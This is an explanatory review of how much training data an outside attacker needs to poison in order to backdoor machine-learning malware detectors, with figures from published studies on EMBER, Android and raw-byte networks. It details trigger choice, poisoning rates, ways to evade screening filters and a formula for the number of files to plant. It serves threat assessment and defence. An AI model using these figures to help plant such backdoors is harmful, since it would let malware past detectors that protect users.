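# How much of a malware detector's training data could an outside attacker control?

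## What does it mean for an outsider to control a share of the training data?

A malware detector is a program that judges whether a file is harmful. The oldest kind looks for signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have taken from known malware. Most commercial products now add a model that learns from examples. The vendor gathers a large set of files, labels each one "malware" or "goodware" (software that is not malicious), and runs an algorithm that learns how the two groups differ. Many of those files come from strangers, so someone who wants the detector to make a particular mistake can try to plant files in the set. Researchers call this data poisoning, and published attacks often need one percent of the training set or less. Whether one percent is a large share depends on who the attacker is and what total the percentage is measured against.

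### How a static detector learns

Static detectors inspect a file without running it. They sit in the middle of a longer chain, which *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs from what vendors disclose. Signature checks come first, then the static model. Files that the model can't classify confidently go to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs the program and records what it does. The faster checks come first, since a signature check takes hundredths of a second and a sandbox run often takes several seconds. Published poisoning attacks mostly target the static model, so malware that gets past a poisoned model may still match a signature or be detected in the sandbox.

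Training algorithms need each file as a list of numbers of fixed length. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a public dataset drawn from 1.1 million Windows programs, set out a conversion scheme that much later research has used. Five of its eight groups of features come from the file's internal structure: general facts such as size, the header fields, the functions the program imports from other libraries, the functions it offers to other programs, and the properties of its sections. The other three groups don't use this structure and record how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look in different parts of the file, and what readable text the file contains. Because the number of imported functions varies between programs, the scheme hashes their names into 1,024 bins and keeps only the bins. In *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a successor dataset, each Windows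 program becomes 2,568 numbers.

The model that Anderson and Roth supply with their data is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and ends in a score, and the scores of all the trees add up to a verdict. Training builds the trees in sequence, choosing tests that correct the errors earlier trees make on the labelled files. It uses only the labels and does not check whether a value has anything to do with harm. If a value turns up only in files labelled goodware, for whatever reason, a test on that value reduces errors, and the value will push a new file's score towards goodware.

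Good detection requires tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, who single out goodware as hard to cover. Companies write programs for their own use, popular software exists in many versions, and different compilers turn the same source code into different files. A model trained on too little ordinary software raises false alarms. A Kaspersky white paper on machine learning gives the removal of an operating-system driver as an example of the harm one mistake can do to a customer. Detectors also lose accuracy as malware changes, and Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, point out that each retraining on newly collected files gives an attacker an opportunity.

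Large vendors collect files through their own products (telemetry), swap them with other companies and buy commercial feeds. One well-known place where files are shared is VirusTotal, a website that checks them with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, anyone may submit a file, the scanning partners receive the results, and paying customers may receive the file itself. The scanners' verdicts can serve as labels. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as goodware if no product flagged it on a re-scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and as malware if at least five unrelated products did. They discarded the rest.

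### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider is someone who can create files and put them into circulation but cannot edit the vendor's database, labels or code. Controlling a share of the training data means only that the outsider decided what is inside those files. The vendor's pipeline determines whether a file gets in, which label it carries, and how the model uses it.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the capabilities that attackers on machine learning may have, and an outsider has only some of them. NIST's definition of training data control includes both inserting and modifying training files, but an outsider can only insert them. Control of test data means altering the files that the finished detector will examine, which any malware author can do to their own malware. An outsider has no control over labels, source code or the model's parameters.

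An employee with access to the training database is in a different position, because they could relabel existing files without planting any. So is someone who has broken into a company that sells labelled files, who could deliver malware already labelled as goodware. The number of files in the wider stream hardly matters for either of them, because both bypass it.

Early work on poisoned image classifiers assumed an even stronger attacker who trains the model for the victim. Severi and colleagues reject that assumption for malware detection, arguing that security companies train in-house or at least control the software on rented machines. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) had already set the same limit in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, where a malware author may supply a file but the engineers who train the detector assign its label. The attacker in *RAMP*, by Xin, Zhang and colleagues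 (2026), can inject only a limited number of files and has no control over how the vendor updates the model.

How much of the training data an outsider controls is separate from how much they know about the detector, which may be a great deal or almost nothing. Many published results are for well-informed attackers. Severi and colleagues concede that their attacks rely on knowing which features the victim's model uses, but Suciu and colleagues note that commercial vendors often keep some features secret. A less informed attacker may therefore need a higher poisoning rate than those reported for well-informed attackers.

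*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of AI use in practice, found that in poisoning studies, attackers tend to control an impractically large fraction of the training data. The finding applies only partly to malware detection, because anti-malware vendors deliberately collect files from strangers. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case in which someone used a code-rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants, which reached VirusTotal. Some of the variants would not run but were still classified there as members of the same ransomware family. Strangers can therefore get manufactured files classified on the platform, but the case is no evidence that any detector learned something wrong from them.

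### Backdoors, clean labels and wrong labels

A poisoner could try to make the detector less accurate overall, but a vendor would probably notice that in routine testing. A backdoor attack is harder to notice. The planted files train the detector to pass any malware that carries a chosen pattern of feature values, called the trigger, while it still treats other files much as before.

Suppose a vendor trains a detector on 1,000 files, 500 of them malware and 500 goodware. Ten of the goodware files are harmless calculator programs from one outsider, who has given them all the same odd pair of properties, say a version number of 77 and a creation date in 1991. The scanners correctly find nothing wrong with the calculators, so the vendor labels them goodware. During training, checking for the odd pair is an easy way for the detector to classify those ten files correctly. Later the outsider releases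 ransomware with the same pair. Its other features move the detector's score towards malware, while the pair moves it towards goodware. If the pair's effect is large enough, the detector lets the ransomware through.

This is a clean-label attack, in which every planted file carries its correct label. It suits an outsider because it doesn't require the vendor to mislabel anything. To test whether adding a trigger would change the labels, Severi and colleagues ran marked goodware in a sandbox and scanned it with two commercial antivirus engines. None of the successfully marked files lost its goodware label.

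Correct labels make the attack harder, however. The calculators already look like goodware, so the detector can classify them correctly without using the odd pair. Xin and colleagues give this as the reason clean-label backdoors are hard to plant. NIST also notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned files than attacks in which the attacker also controls the labels.

Suppose the outsider plants ten pieces of ransomware with the odd pair. If the scanners recognise them, the vendor labels them as malware, and the detector learns, if anything, to treat the pair as a sign of malware. The attack succeeds only if the files enter the training set as goodware, which makes it a wrong-label attack. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) compared the effects of wrong and correct labels, using altered malware without a trigger.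 Their detector caught less malware when they labelled the planted files as benign, but its performance stayed stable when they labelled them correctly.

An outsider cannot set a file's label directly but may be able to make antivirus scanners mislabel it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, model an attacker who can only submit files to an antivirus labelling service and observe the verdicts. In their simulated pipeline, this was enough to get wrong labels into the training data. An outsider could therefore carry out a wrong-label attack in principle, but only if the scanners' error lasts until the vendor finalizes the label for training.

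### One percent of what?

A poisoning rate means little unless its denominator is stated. The whole-set rate is the share of all training files that are poisoned. The class rate is the share within one class, which for clean-label attacks is goodware. In the invented case above, ten calculators in a training set of 1,000 files, 500 of them goodware, give a whole-set rate of 1% and a class rate of 2%.

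The same doubling occurs at realistic size. Severi and colleagues trained on EMBER's 600,000 labelled files, half malware and half goodware, and one of their main settings used 6,000 poisoned goodware files. That is 1% of the set but about 2% of the goodware. (If the 6,000 come on top of the existing files instead of replacing some of them, the figures are 0.99% and 1.96%.)

Dividing the whole-set rate by goodware's share of the set gives the class rate. In a balanced set the class rate is double the whole-set rate, but many sets are not balanced. Drebin, an Android collection that Severi and colleagues also attacked, holds 123,453 goodware apps and only 5,560 malicious ones. One percent of that set is about 1,290 apps, or just over 1% of the goodware. In a set where one file in ten is goodware, a whole-set rate of 1% would be a tenth of the goodware.

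For an outsider who plants clean-label files, the class rate is usually the more useful measure. Joyce and colleagues, for example, filled separate quotas for malware and goodware. In such a pipeline, a surge in new malware does not reduce the planted files' share of the goodware.

### From a rate to a number of files

Whether an outsider could reach a published poisoning rate depends on how many poisoned files the attack requires in the training set, how many genuine files the vendor could have drawn instead, and what fraction of the planted files survives filtering.

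They fit together simply if the vendor draws at random. Call the required class rate c. Let E be the number of genuine goodware files that have passed the filters and are eligible for training, P the number of files the outsider plants, and s the fraction of those that also pass. The planted share of the eligible goodware is then sP / (E + sP), and the outsider reaches the required rate, on average, by planting

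P = cE / (s(1 − c)).

Suppose a vendor fills 300,000 goodware places in its training set from a pool of one million genuine eligible files, and an attack needs 6,000 of those places, or 2% of the class. About 20,400 planted files must then reach the pool. If half of the planted files survive filtering, the outsider has to circulate roughly 41,000. If one in a hundred survives, the outsider has to circulate about two million. The training set contains 6,000 poisoned files in both cases, so a researcher who counts only those files can't tell the two attacks apart.

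The formula treats s as a constant, which probably overstates the outsider's share. Files from a single author tend to resemble one another, and some pipelines keep only one of several near-duplicates, as Joyce and colleagues' did within each week. Such a pipeline removes a larger fraction of the author's files as their number rises, so planting twice as many may not double the share.

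## How many poisoned files do published backdoor attacks need?

The number of files an outsider must plant depends on the class rate an attack requires, which can only be found by experiment. Against detectors trained on 600,000 labelled files from EMBER, one team hid marked malware with a single poisoned file, while another needed about 50,000 to hide one chosen piece of malware. Most of this difference comes from the kind of model attacked and what each team let its attacker know and change.

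To measure an attack, researchers train a detector on a collection that includes goodware marked with a trigger, then test it on separate malware with the same trigger. Marked-malware accuracy is the share of this malware that the detector still catches, so a low figure means a strong attack. Several teams count only malware that an unpoisoned detector recognised, so accuracy starts at 100%. Others report attack success, the share that gets through, and subtracting it from 100% gives nearly the same measure as marked-malware accuracy.

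### When the attacker knows everything

Severi and colleagues first tested an attacker who knew the full training set and model and could set any of EMBER's 2,351 features to any value found in real goodware. The target was LightGBM, the type of decision-tree model supplied with EMBER. With an eight-feature trigger, 1,500 poisoned files (0.25% of the training set and 0.5% of its goodware) reduced the model's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger to 31%. That accuracy fell to 10% with 3,000 files and to 2.8% with 6,000 (1% of the training set and 2% of its goodware). Accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

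The size of the trigger mattered as much as the number of files, so a poisoning rate means little without it. A four-feature trigger on 6,000 files left 40%, while a 16-feature trigger on 1,500 files left 2.5%.

Against a four-layer neural network trained on the same data, by contrast, adding more poisoned files made one of the team's 16-feature triggers less effective. The network still detected 21% of malware carrying the trigger with 3,000 poisoned files, 37% with 6,000 and 54% with 12,000. Triggers with many more features reduced detection to below 1%.

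In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (2023), Tian, Qiu and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned files against a similar network, also trained on EMBER. Thirty files, 0.01% of the goodware and 0.005% of the whole training set, cut the network's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger to 0.013%. The harmless programs they altered were untypical of goodware, so the network had little besides the trigger to classify them by. The trigger's values were rare in the training data, so the network could learn to associate them with goodware without making new mistakes on genuine files. Much of the reduction in files came from the choice of programs to alter. When the team put one of Severi and colleagues' triggers on 30 files, accuracy on malware carrying that trigger fell to 48% with an older method of choosing the files and to 6% with the new one.

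Tian and colleagues also state that one poisoned file can be enough on EMBER. They varied the number of poisoned files from one to 10,000, along with how typical the chosen goodware was, and averaged the results over five runs. A single file, 0.00017% of the 600,000 in the set, could reduce the network's accuracy on marked malware to 0%. This supports the claim for this network with a 16-feature trigger and a well-chosen file, but the paper does not report how many different single files would have worked. The EMBER test also confirmed that adding files can weaken the attack, as happened with large numbers of typical goodware files. On Android, the team puts the minimum at ten files.

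Such small numbers also depend on how the detector's builder prepares the data. Tian and colleagues retrained the network after capping extreme feature values and merging ranges that held few files. A small number of poisoned files then had no backdoor effect, and 2,000 still left 41%, even though the simulated attacker knew about the change. The change raised false alarms from 0.48% to 0.74% of goodware.

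Low accuracy on malware carrying a trigger doesn't always show that poisoning worked, because some triggers hide malware on their own. Tian and colleagues tested an earlier type of trigger, which imitates common goodware, on networks trained without poisoned files. The EMBER network caught 19% of malware carrying a 16-feature version, and an Android network caught 1% with a 32-feature version. With the team's own rare-value triggers, the clean EMBER network still caught all the malware, so the poisoned files account for the whole drop in accuracy in that case.

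### Changing only what a working program allows

Researchers can write any value into a table of features, but changes to a real program have to keep it working. Most of EMBER's features either come from hashing or change when other features do, and Severi and colleagues found only 17 that they could set reliably in arbitrary Windows programs. When they used those 17 features and 6,000 poisoned files, LightGBM still caught between 56% and 83% of marked malware in the runs they used to test defences. They needed about 12,000 poisoned files, 2% of the set and 4% of the goodware, to match what free editing had achieved at 1%.

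The same restriction barely weakened the attack on a neural network. Tian and colleagues limited themselves to 16 editable features and took their goodware from EMBER's test set instead of its training set, but 30 poisoned files still cut the network's accuracy on marked malware to 0.018%.

Both teams also added their triggers to real programs to check whether the programs still ran. Severi and colleagues' tool failed on 25 of 100 harmless programs with the trigger meant for LightGBM, mostly because the programs were already too large for it. Tian and colleagues could not use 12 of 100. An attacker therefore needs to start with some spare programs, but the same number of poisoned files must still reach the training set.

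Severi and colleagues repeated the experiment on PDF files and Android apps under similar limits. Their PDF collection, Contagio, held 10,000 files, half of them harmless, and the detector was a random forest, another model built from decision trees. With 1.5% of the training files poisoned, the detector detected an average of 21% of marked malware. If the whole collection was used for training, 1.5% is about 150 files, or 3% of the harmless ones. Results at lower rates varied widely from run to run.

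In the attack on Drebin, a dataset of Android apps, the attacker could add entries to an app's list of permissions and hardware needs but could not remove anything, and had to work out the trigger on a substitute model. Poisoning 2% of the dataset, about 2,600 apps, left a linear detector catching 43% of malware that carried the trigger. Because most of Drebin is goodware, those apps make up only 2.1% of the goodware. That is a smaller share of the goodware than in the PDF attack, even though the poisoned share of the whole dataset is larger.

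Tian and colleagues again needed much less poisoned data. They trained a network on 220,000 apps, 120,000 of them goodware, from AndroZoo, a research archive of Android software. When the attacker could edit apps freely, 100 poisoned apps (0.08% of the goodware) cut the detection rate for malware carrying the backdoor trigger to 1.7%. An attacker who could change only an app's declared components, and who worked from separate data, did at least as well with the same number of poisoned apps.

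### Attackers who have to guess

Severi and colleagues tested how much the attack weakens when the attacker doesn't know the model. They designed a trigger on their neural network and used it against LightGBM. At a 1% poisoning rate, LightGBM still detected about 18% of the malware carrying the trigger. It detected 0.06% when the attacker designed the same kind of 16-feature trigger using the LightGBM model itself. Knowing the training data mattered less. In a separate test, an attacker with a fifth of the training set came within about four percentage points of one who had all of it.

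The limits weakened the attack more when combined. One attacker could edit only the 17 features and learn about LightGBM only by submitting files and reading its output. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the model still caught 45% of marked malware. Severi and colleagues call this attack slightly weaker than one with direct access to the model, but in one of their direct-access runs the model caught 56%. Differences of about ten points may therefore just be variation between runs.

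The paper's most limited attacker had the 17 features, a substitute model and a fifth of the data, and used the trigger type that blends in best with goodware. The detector's accuracy on marked malware fell by only about 10.8 points when 1% of the training set was poisoned, and by about 40 points at 4%, which is 24,000 files, or 8% of the goodware. Even at 4%, the detector would still have caught roughly 60% of the marked malware.

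Tian and colleagues' result with 30 files did not carry over to LightGBM, which uses decision trees. They used a neural network to help choose the files and trigger, and found the attack relatively ineffective against LightGBM at 300, 3,000 and 6,000 files. They attribute this to the if-then rules inside decision trees. An Android attack did transfer well from a neural network to a linear detector. But an outsider who doesn't know whether a vendor uses trees or a network cannot count on a few dozen files being enough.

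In all of these tests, the attacker still knew which features the detector uses. Tian and colleagues concede that this assumption may be impractical. The rates are therefore not estimates for an outsider who has to guess the features.

### Detectors that read raw bytes

MalConv is a neural network that learns its own features from a program's bytes, so it has no feature list to keep secret. In 2023, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano attacked MalConv and a similar network called AvastNet in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*. They trained both networks on 500,000 programs, then updated them with about 64,000 more, half of them goodware, and poisoned only the update.

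Simple triggers, which were fixed strings of random bytes, hardly worked when the labels were correct. MalConv still caught more than 91% of malware carrying the trigger when poisoned files made up 30% of the update. AvastNet was more vulnerable but still caught 61% in the attacker's best case. When the team also falsified the labels, simple triggers got about 90% of malware past both networks.

The team then replaced the fixed string with a pattern in the network's internal values, which many different byte sequences can produce. With this second attack, the result depended on how much the attacker knew:

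- With full access to MalConv, the attacker got every marked file past it at a rate of 0.1%.
- With the network's design and a fifth of its original training data, but not its learned parameters, the attacker got 38% past it at 3%.
- With the design alone, the attacker got 32% past it at 9%.

Without access to the model, the attacker thus used a poisoning rate at least thirty times as high, and the attack still lost most of its effect. The file counts for these percentages are uncertain because the paper uses more than one denominator. It equates 0.1% with 32 files in a set of 32,000, although it describes an update of about 64,000. It also equates 3% with 15,000 files, which would be the right count for the original 500,000.

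Xin and colleagues gave their attacker only the scores that the detector returned for submitted files, not its design or parameters. They updated pretrained networks with 32,000 programs, 320 of which were poisoned goodware (1% of the update, 2% of its goodware). With a plain trigger, 5% of marked malware got past MalConv, which agrees with the result from Milan. They then tried altering the goodware so that the detector scored it as more malicious, and adding the trigger afterward. With the same number of files, 65% to 73% of marked malware got through, depending on the variant. These are averages over five runs. The paper's summary gives more than 90% for MalConv, which some single runs reached.

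A later version of MalConv designed for very long files missed only about 14% of marked malware, but that resistance depended on the trigger. Xin and colleagues also combined their method with trigger designs from two other published attacks. At the same 1%, one design got more than 99% of marked malware past this version too, while the other got 2% or 82% past it, depending on the variant.

Both studies report the poisoned files as a percentage of the data used in the update. The files made up a far smaller share of all the data the networks had learned from, so these percentages are hard to compare with those for a detector that a vendor trains from scratch each time.

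### Newer data and better-chosen files

EMBER's first version dates from 2018, and an attack tuned to an old benchmark may do worse on current software. In 2026, Utomo and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on LightGBM with two generations of EMBER data. One training set held 120,000 files from a 2018 version of EMBER, and the other held 208,000 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024. Both were half goodware, and the attacker could alter only 17 or 19 features. The poisoning rate was 1% for both sets. Utomo and colleagues don't specify what the 1% is a share of, but their detection figures are consistent with 1,200 poisoned files in the smaller set, which is 1% of all files and 2% of the goodware.

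When the team poisoned randomly chosen goodware, the attack was much weaker on the newer data. With two of Severi and colleagues' triggers, the detector's accuracy on marked malware was 22% and 30% on the 2018 files, but 84% and 85% on EMBER2024. Across all eight ways of setting the trigger's values, accuracy on EMBER2024's marked malware stayed between 83% and 97%. A vendor relying on the older figures would have considerably overestimated this attack. The two datasets also differ in size and in their mix of programs, so the age of the data may not be the only cause.

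That protection disappeared when the attacker poisoned goodware that resembles malware. On EMBER2024, the same two triggers then left about 1% and the weakest of the eight left 33%, with no change in the number of poisoned files. Tian and colleagues and Xin and colleagues found similar results with other models, so which harmless files an attacker plants can matter more than how many. Utomo and colleagues altered only the numerical descriptions of files and built no working programs, so their figures are a best case for the attacker.

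Benchmarks also give the attacker a varied supply of files to poison. In most of these experiments, the poisoned files begin as genuine programs from the same collection as the rest of the training data, so 6,000 poisoned files can be altered versions of 6,000 different programs. An outsider would have to find equally varied programs elsewhere, without seeing the vendor's files. Severi and colleagues suggest that an advanced attacker might write software for this purpose, but none of their rates come from such files.

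### Hiding one family or one file

Most of these backdoors would protect any malware that carries the trigger, including a competitor's, which criminals have little reason to want. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an Android backdoor that protects only the attacker's own malware family. Its trigger works in combination with traits the family already shares, so the detector still catches most other malware that carries the trigger.

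The advantage of the selective backdoor is that it is harder to detect. Yang and colleagues tested a tool that inspects finished models for backdoors. It recognised models poisoned by Severi and colleagues' method well, scoring 0.919 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it did not detect the selective backdoor. The tests used a collection of 149,534 apps, nine in ten of them goodware. One percent of a set that size is about 1,500 apps, or 1.1% of the goodware.

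An attack that hides only one chosen malware file does not necessarily need fewer poisoned files. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) tested such an attack 23,400 times on EMBER's 600,000 training files. The attack needed no access to the model and only added inert parts to programs. Hiding a file completely required poisoning an average of 8.7% of the training set against LightGBM and 7.5% against a small neural network. Lowering detection to 50% required 4.1% and 3.7%, respectively.

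On a set of 600,000 files, 8.7% is about 52,000, which is more than 17% of the goodware. The paper's pseudocode applies the percentage to the goodware alone, which would halve the count. Shapira and colleagues explain that a trigger using so few features needs more files to take effect. They expect that an outsider would have to upload a few million files for a real attack to succeed completely.

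### Poisoned files that screening would remove

Headline rates also depend on the vendor training on every poisoned file. Severi and colleagues tested what happens if the vendor first runs an isolation forest, an algorithm that picks out files unlike the rest. Against two of their three trigger types, it found all 6,000 poisoned files, and LightGBM went back to catching 99% of marked malware. It also discarded about 11,000 genuine goodware files, under 4% of the total. Filtering worked only when the algorithm used just the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

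The filter found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files that used their third trigger type, which imitates common goodware. However, this attack was already weak when limited to editable features. With 1% of the training files poisoned, the detector still caught 83% of the malware carrying the trigger. On LightGBM in 2021, an attacker therefore had to choose between a strong trigger and one that was hard to filter out.

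By 2026, an attacker could evade most of the filtering with little loss of effectiveness. In Utomo and colleagues' tests on EMBER2024, the filter found every poisoned file carrying either of the two strongest triggers. Another trigger, with its values set in a different way, was almost as effective. The detector still caught about 1% of the malware carrying it, and the filter found only 10% of its poisoned files. With the weakest of the eight triggers, the detector still caught 33% of the malware, and the filter found none of the poisoned files. The share of poisoned files that survives this kind of screening can therefore range from none to all, depending on the trigger.

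Very small attacks are even harder to find. An isolation forest caught none of Tian and colleagues' 30 poisoned files and discarded 6,839 genuine ones. Xin and colleagues tried a training method designed to isolate poisoned files. It found none of the 320 in MalConv's update and cut the network's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 56%.

### The requirements in common units

The table gives poisoned files as a share of all training files and of the goodware. "Free" means that the attacker could set any feature, and "editable" means that the attacker could set only features that can be changed without breaking the program. For the raw-byte networks, all shares refer to the update. Counts marked "about" are calculated from published percentages, and ranges in the last column cover different variants of an attack.

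| Study and target | Attacker | Training files | Poisoned files | Whole-set rate | Class rate | Marked-malware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, LightGBM | Knows model and data; free | 600,000 | 1,500 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Same | Same | 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Same | Knows model and data; editable | 600,000 | 12,000 | 2% | 4% | Similar to free editing at 1% |
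| Same | Can only query the model; editable | 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% | 2% | 45% |
| Same | Substitute model, a fifth of the data; editable | 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% | 2% | About 89% |
| Same | Same | 600,000 | 24,000 | 4% | 8% | About 60% |
| Same team, PDF random forest | Editable | Up to 10,000 | About 150 | 1.5% | 3% | 21% |
| Same team, Android linear model | Substitute model; editable | Up to 129,000 | About 2,600 | 2% | 2.1% | 43% |
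| Tian and colleagues, EMBER network | Knows model and data; free | 600,000 | 30 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.013% |
| Same | Knows model type, separate data; editable | 600,000 | 30 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.018% |
| Same team, LightGBM | Substitute model, separate data; editable | 600,000 | Up to 6,000 | Up to 1% | Up to 2% | Attack relatively ineffective |
| Same team, Android network | Knows model and data; free | 220,000 | 100 | 0.05% | 0.08% | 1.7% |
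| Shapira and colleagues, LightGBM | No access to model; editable | 600,000 | About 52,000 | 8.7% | 17.4% | 0%, for one chosen file |
| D'Onghia and colleagues, MalConv | Simple trigger | About 64,000 | About 19,000 | 30% | About 60% | 91.5% |
| Same | Internal pattern; full access to model | About 64,000 | 32 | 0.05–0.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 0% |
| Same | Internal pattern; design and a fifth of the data | About 64,000 | About 1,900 to 15,000 | 3% | About 6% | 62% |
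| Same | Internal pattern; design only | About 64,000 | About 5,800 to 45,000 | 9% | About 18% | 68% |
| Xin and colleagues, MalConv | Sees scores only | 32,000 | 320 | 1% | 2% | 27–35% |
| Utomo and colleagues, LightGBM on EMBER2024 | Random goodware; editable | 208,000 | About 2,080 | 1% | 2% | 83–97% |
| Same | Malware-like goodware; editable | 208,000 | About 2,080 | 1% | 2% | 1–33% |

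## Does the requirement grow with the size of the training set?

Most published attacks on EMBER detectors used the same 600,000 training files, while a large vendor may train on a hundred times as many. Applying the results to such a vendor requires knowing whether an attack needs a certain share of the training set or a certain number of files.

Severi and colleagues got 97% of marked malware past LightGBM with 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set. If the attack depends on the poisoned share, it would need 600,000 poisoned files in a training set of 60 million, so collecting more data would help defend against it. If it depends on the number of poisoned files, 6,000 would still be enough at 0.01% of the larger set, and collecting more data would give little protection. The number required may also grow, but more slowly than the training set.

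### Neural networks and empty regions

Tian and colleagues' attack on a neural network relied on untypical goodware and rare trigger values, and they use a toy example to show why it needs both. If the poisoned goodware is typical, the network already classifies it correctly and learns little from the trigger. If the trigger value is common, the network can't change how it treats that value without making mistakes on the many genuine files that share it.

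More genuine data may not undo this, and simple arithmetic suggests why. The team's EMBER network takes features rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose nearly all files have values between −1 and 1 on some feature, while marked files have 100. A weight of −0.05 on that feature lowers a marked file's malware score by 5 but moves an ordinary file's score by at most 0.05. Another million ordinary files would do little to change the weight, because it hardly affects their scores.

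Severi and colleagues describe poisoned files as competing with the genuine files around them. On this account, the requirement depends on how many genuine files share the trigger's values. Their rare-value triggers no longer matched any genuine file once they included three or four features, but triggers that imitate common goodware still matched hundreds or thousands of files, even with 32 features.

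If a vendor collects a hundred times as many files of the same kind, the number that match an imitating trigger grows from thousands to hundreds of thousands, and the attacker probably needs more poisoned files to counter them. For a trigger in an empty region, a fixed number could be enough if the region stays empty. But a larger collection also contains more odd software, so a combination absent from 600,000 files may turn up among 60 million.

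### Decision trees and the smallest leaf

In a decision tree, files that get the same results on its tests share a leaf and receive the same score. Developers usually set a minimum leaf size so that the tree doesn't memorise oddities. For EMBER2024's baseline LightGBM detector, Joyce and colleagues required at least 100 training files per leaf and trained 500 trees with 64 leaves each. The baseline for SOREL-20M, a public dataset of about 20 million files, uses the same settings.

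Suppose an outsider plants goodware files that share a feature value no other file has. With 30 planted files, the tree can't split on that value, because the resulting leaf would be smaller than the minimum leaf size. With 300, the tree can give them their own leaf with a strong goodware score, and malware that later carries the value will end up in the same leaf.

This limit does not depend on the size of the training set. A hundred files are about 0.004% of EMBER2024's 2.6 million training files, but 0.4% of the 26,000 Linux programs that Joyce and colleagues used to train a separate detector with the same settings.

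A decision tree can pick out a very small group of training examples if its settings allow. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) reports an experiment in which ordinary single trees were trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The attacker added zeros with a small extra pattern and the label "one". Poisoning 0.01% of the training set, roughly one image, made the trees misclassify almost every zero with that pattern. The wrong labels helped the attack because they gave the tree a clear error to correct. Clean-label files usually leave a much smaller error.

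Because LightGBM combines many trees, the whole detector can learn to recognise a group of files smaller than the leaf minimum. One tree might put the 30 planted files in a leaf with 80 genuine goodware files that share one of the trigger's values. Another tree might use a second trigger value and group the 30 with 80 different goodware files. Both trees push a file towards goodware only if it has both values, so together they can single out a group that neither could isolate alone.

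If the two values usually occur together in genuine software, both trees will group the planted files with mostly the same other files, so the detector will separate the marked files less sharply. The trees may not use the trigger at all if another feature already identifies the planted files as goodware.

### Competition for a place in the tree

A tree with 64 leaves has room for only 63 tests, and LightGBM chooses those that most reduce the detector's total error on the training files. For a test that isolates *n* poisoned goodware files from a much larger group, the gain is roughly

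*n* × *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of malware that the existing trees assign to each file. If the 300 planted files look like ordinary goodware and *p* is 0.05, the gain is about 16. Suppose the weakest test in the tree has a gain of 10, so that the trigger test gets a place. With a hundred times as many genuine files of the same kind, the weakest test has a gain of about 1,000. The outsider would then need some 19,000 files to compete with it.

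This part of the requirement therefore grows with the training set, unlike the leaf minimum. Later trees weaken this effect because they are fitted to the errors that earlier trees leave, and the gains from genuine patterns shrink as the detector learns them. 500 trees can hold 31,500 tests, and a vendor with more data may train more or larger trees. For LightGBM, the requirement probably grows with the training set, though perhaps less than proportionally.

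Tian and colleagues' attacks worked poorly against LightGBM, although even the smallest used 300 files, enough to fill a leaf under EMBER2024's settings. This also suggests that leaf size is not the only obstacle.

### Better files or more files

The same formula gives a gain of 120 for 30 goodware files that look like malware, with *p* at 0.8. That is more than seven times the gain from the 300 ordinary files, although a leaf minimum of 100 would still prevent a tree from isolating the 30 files. This reasoning fits the results of Utomo and colleagues, whose attack on EMBER2024 became far stronger when they switched from random to malware-like goodware.

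Tian and colleagues varied both the number and the choice of poisoned files in tests on a neural network. They poisoned 30, 150 or 300 files in EMBER's training set (0.01%, 0.05% or 0.1% of its goodware). They chose either goodware that was untypical of its class or, by an older method, goodware whose features were closest to those of malware. The table gives the network's accuracy on marked malware for eight-feature triggers, averaged over five runs.

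| Trigger | Choice of goodware | No poisoning | 30 files | 150 files | 300 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues' rare values | Untypical | 100% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Same | Older method | 100% | 0.04% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Severi and colleagues' low-influence values | Untypical | 100% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Same | Older method | 100% | 55% | 16% | 12% |
| Imitation of common goodware | Untypical | 26% | 34% | 21% | 14% |
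| Same | Older method | 26% | 51% | 48% | 47% |

With the best trigger and choice of files, 30 poisoned files were already enough, so using 300 brought no further gain. More files helped most where the attack started out weak. With the imitating trigger, poisoning could even make the malware easier to detect. A network trained without poisoned files caught 26% of the malware carrying that trigger, while one trained with 30 poisoned files chosen by the older method caught 51%.

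On Android, the number of files mattered more. Tian and colleagues used a four-feature trigger and untypical goodware to reduce accuracy on marked malware to 53% with 10 files, 7.5% with 100 and 1.4% with 1,000. They think the difference arises because Android features are either present or absent, which leaves fewer rare values to use.

When Severi and colleagues could edit every feature, their attacks on LightGBM consistently worked better with more poisoned files. With one four-feature trigger, accuracy on marked malware fell from 66% at 1,500 files to 56% at 3,000, 40% at 6,000 and 20% at 12,000. More poisoned files did not consistently help against their neural network. Its accuracy on malware with a 16-feature imitating trigger stayed at about 11% from 3,000 to 12,000 files, and with another kind of trigger its accuracy rose as they added files.

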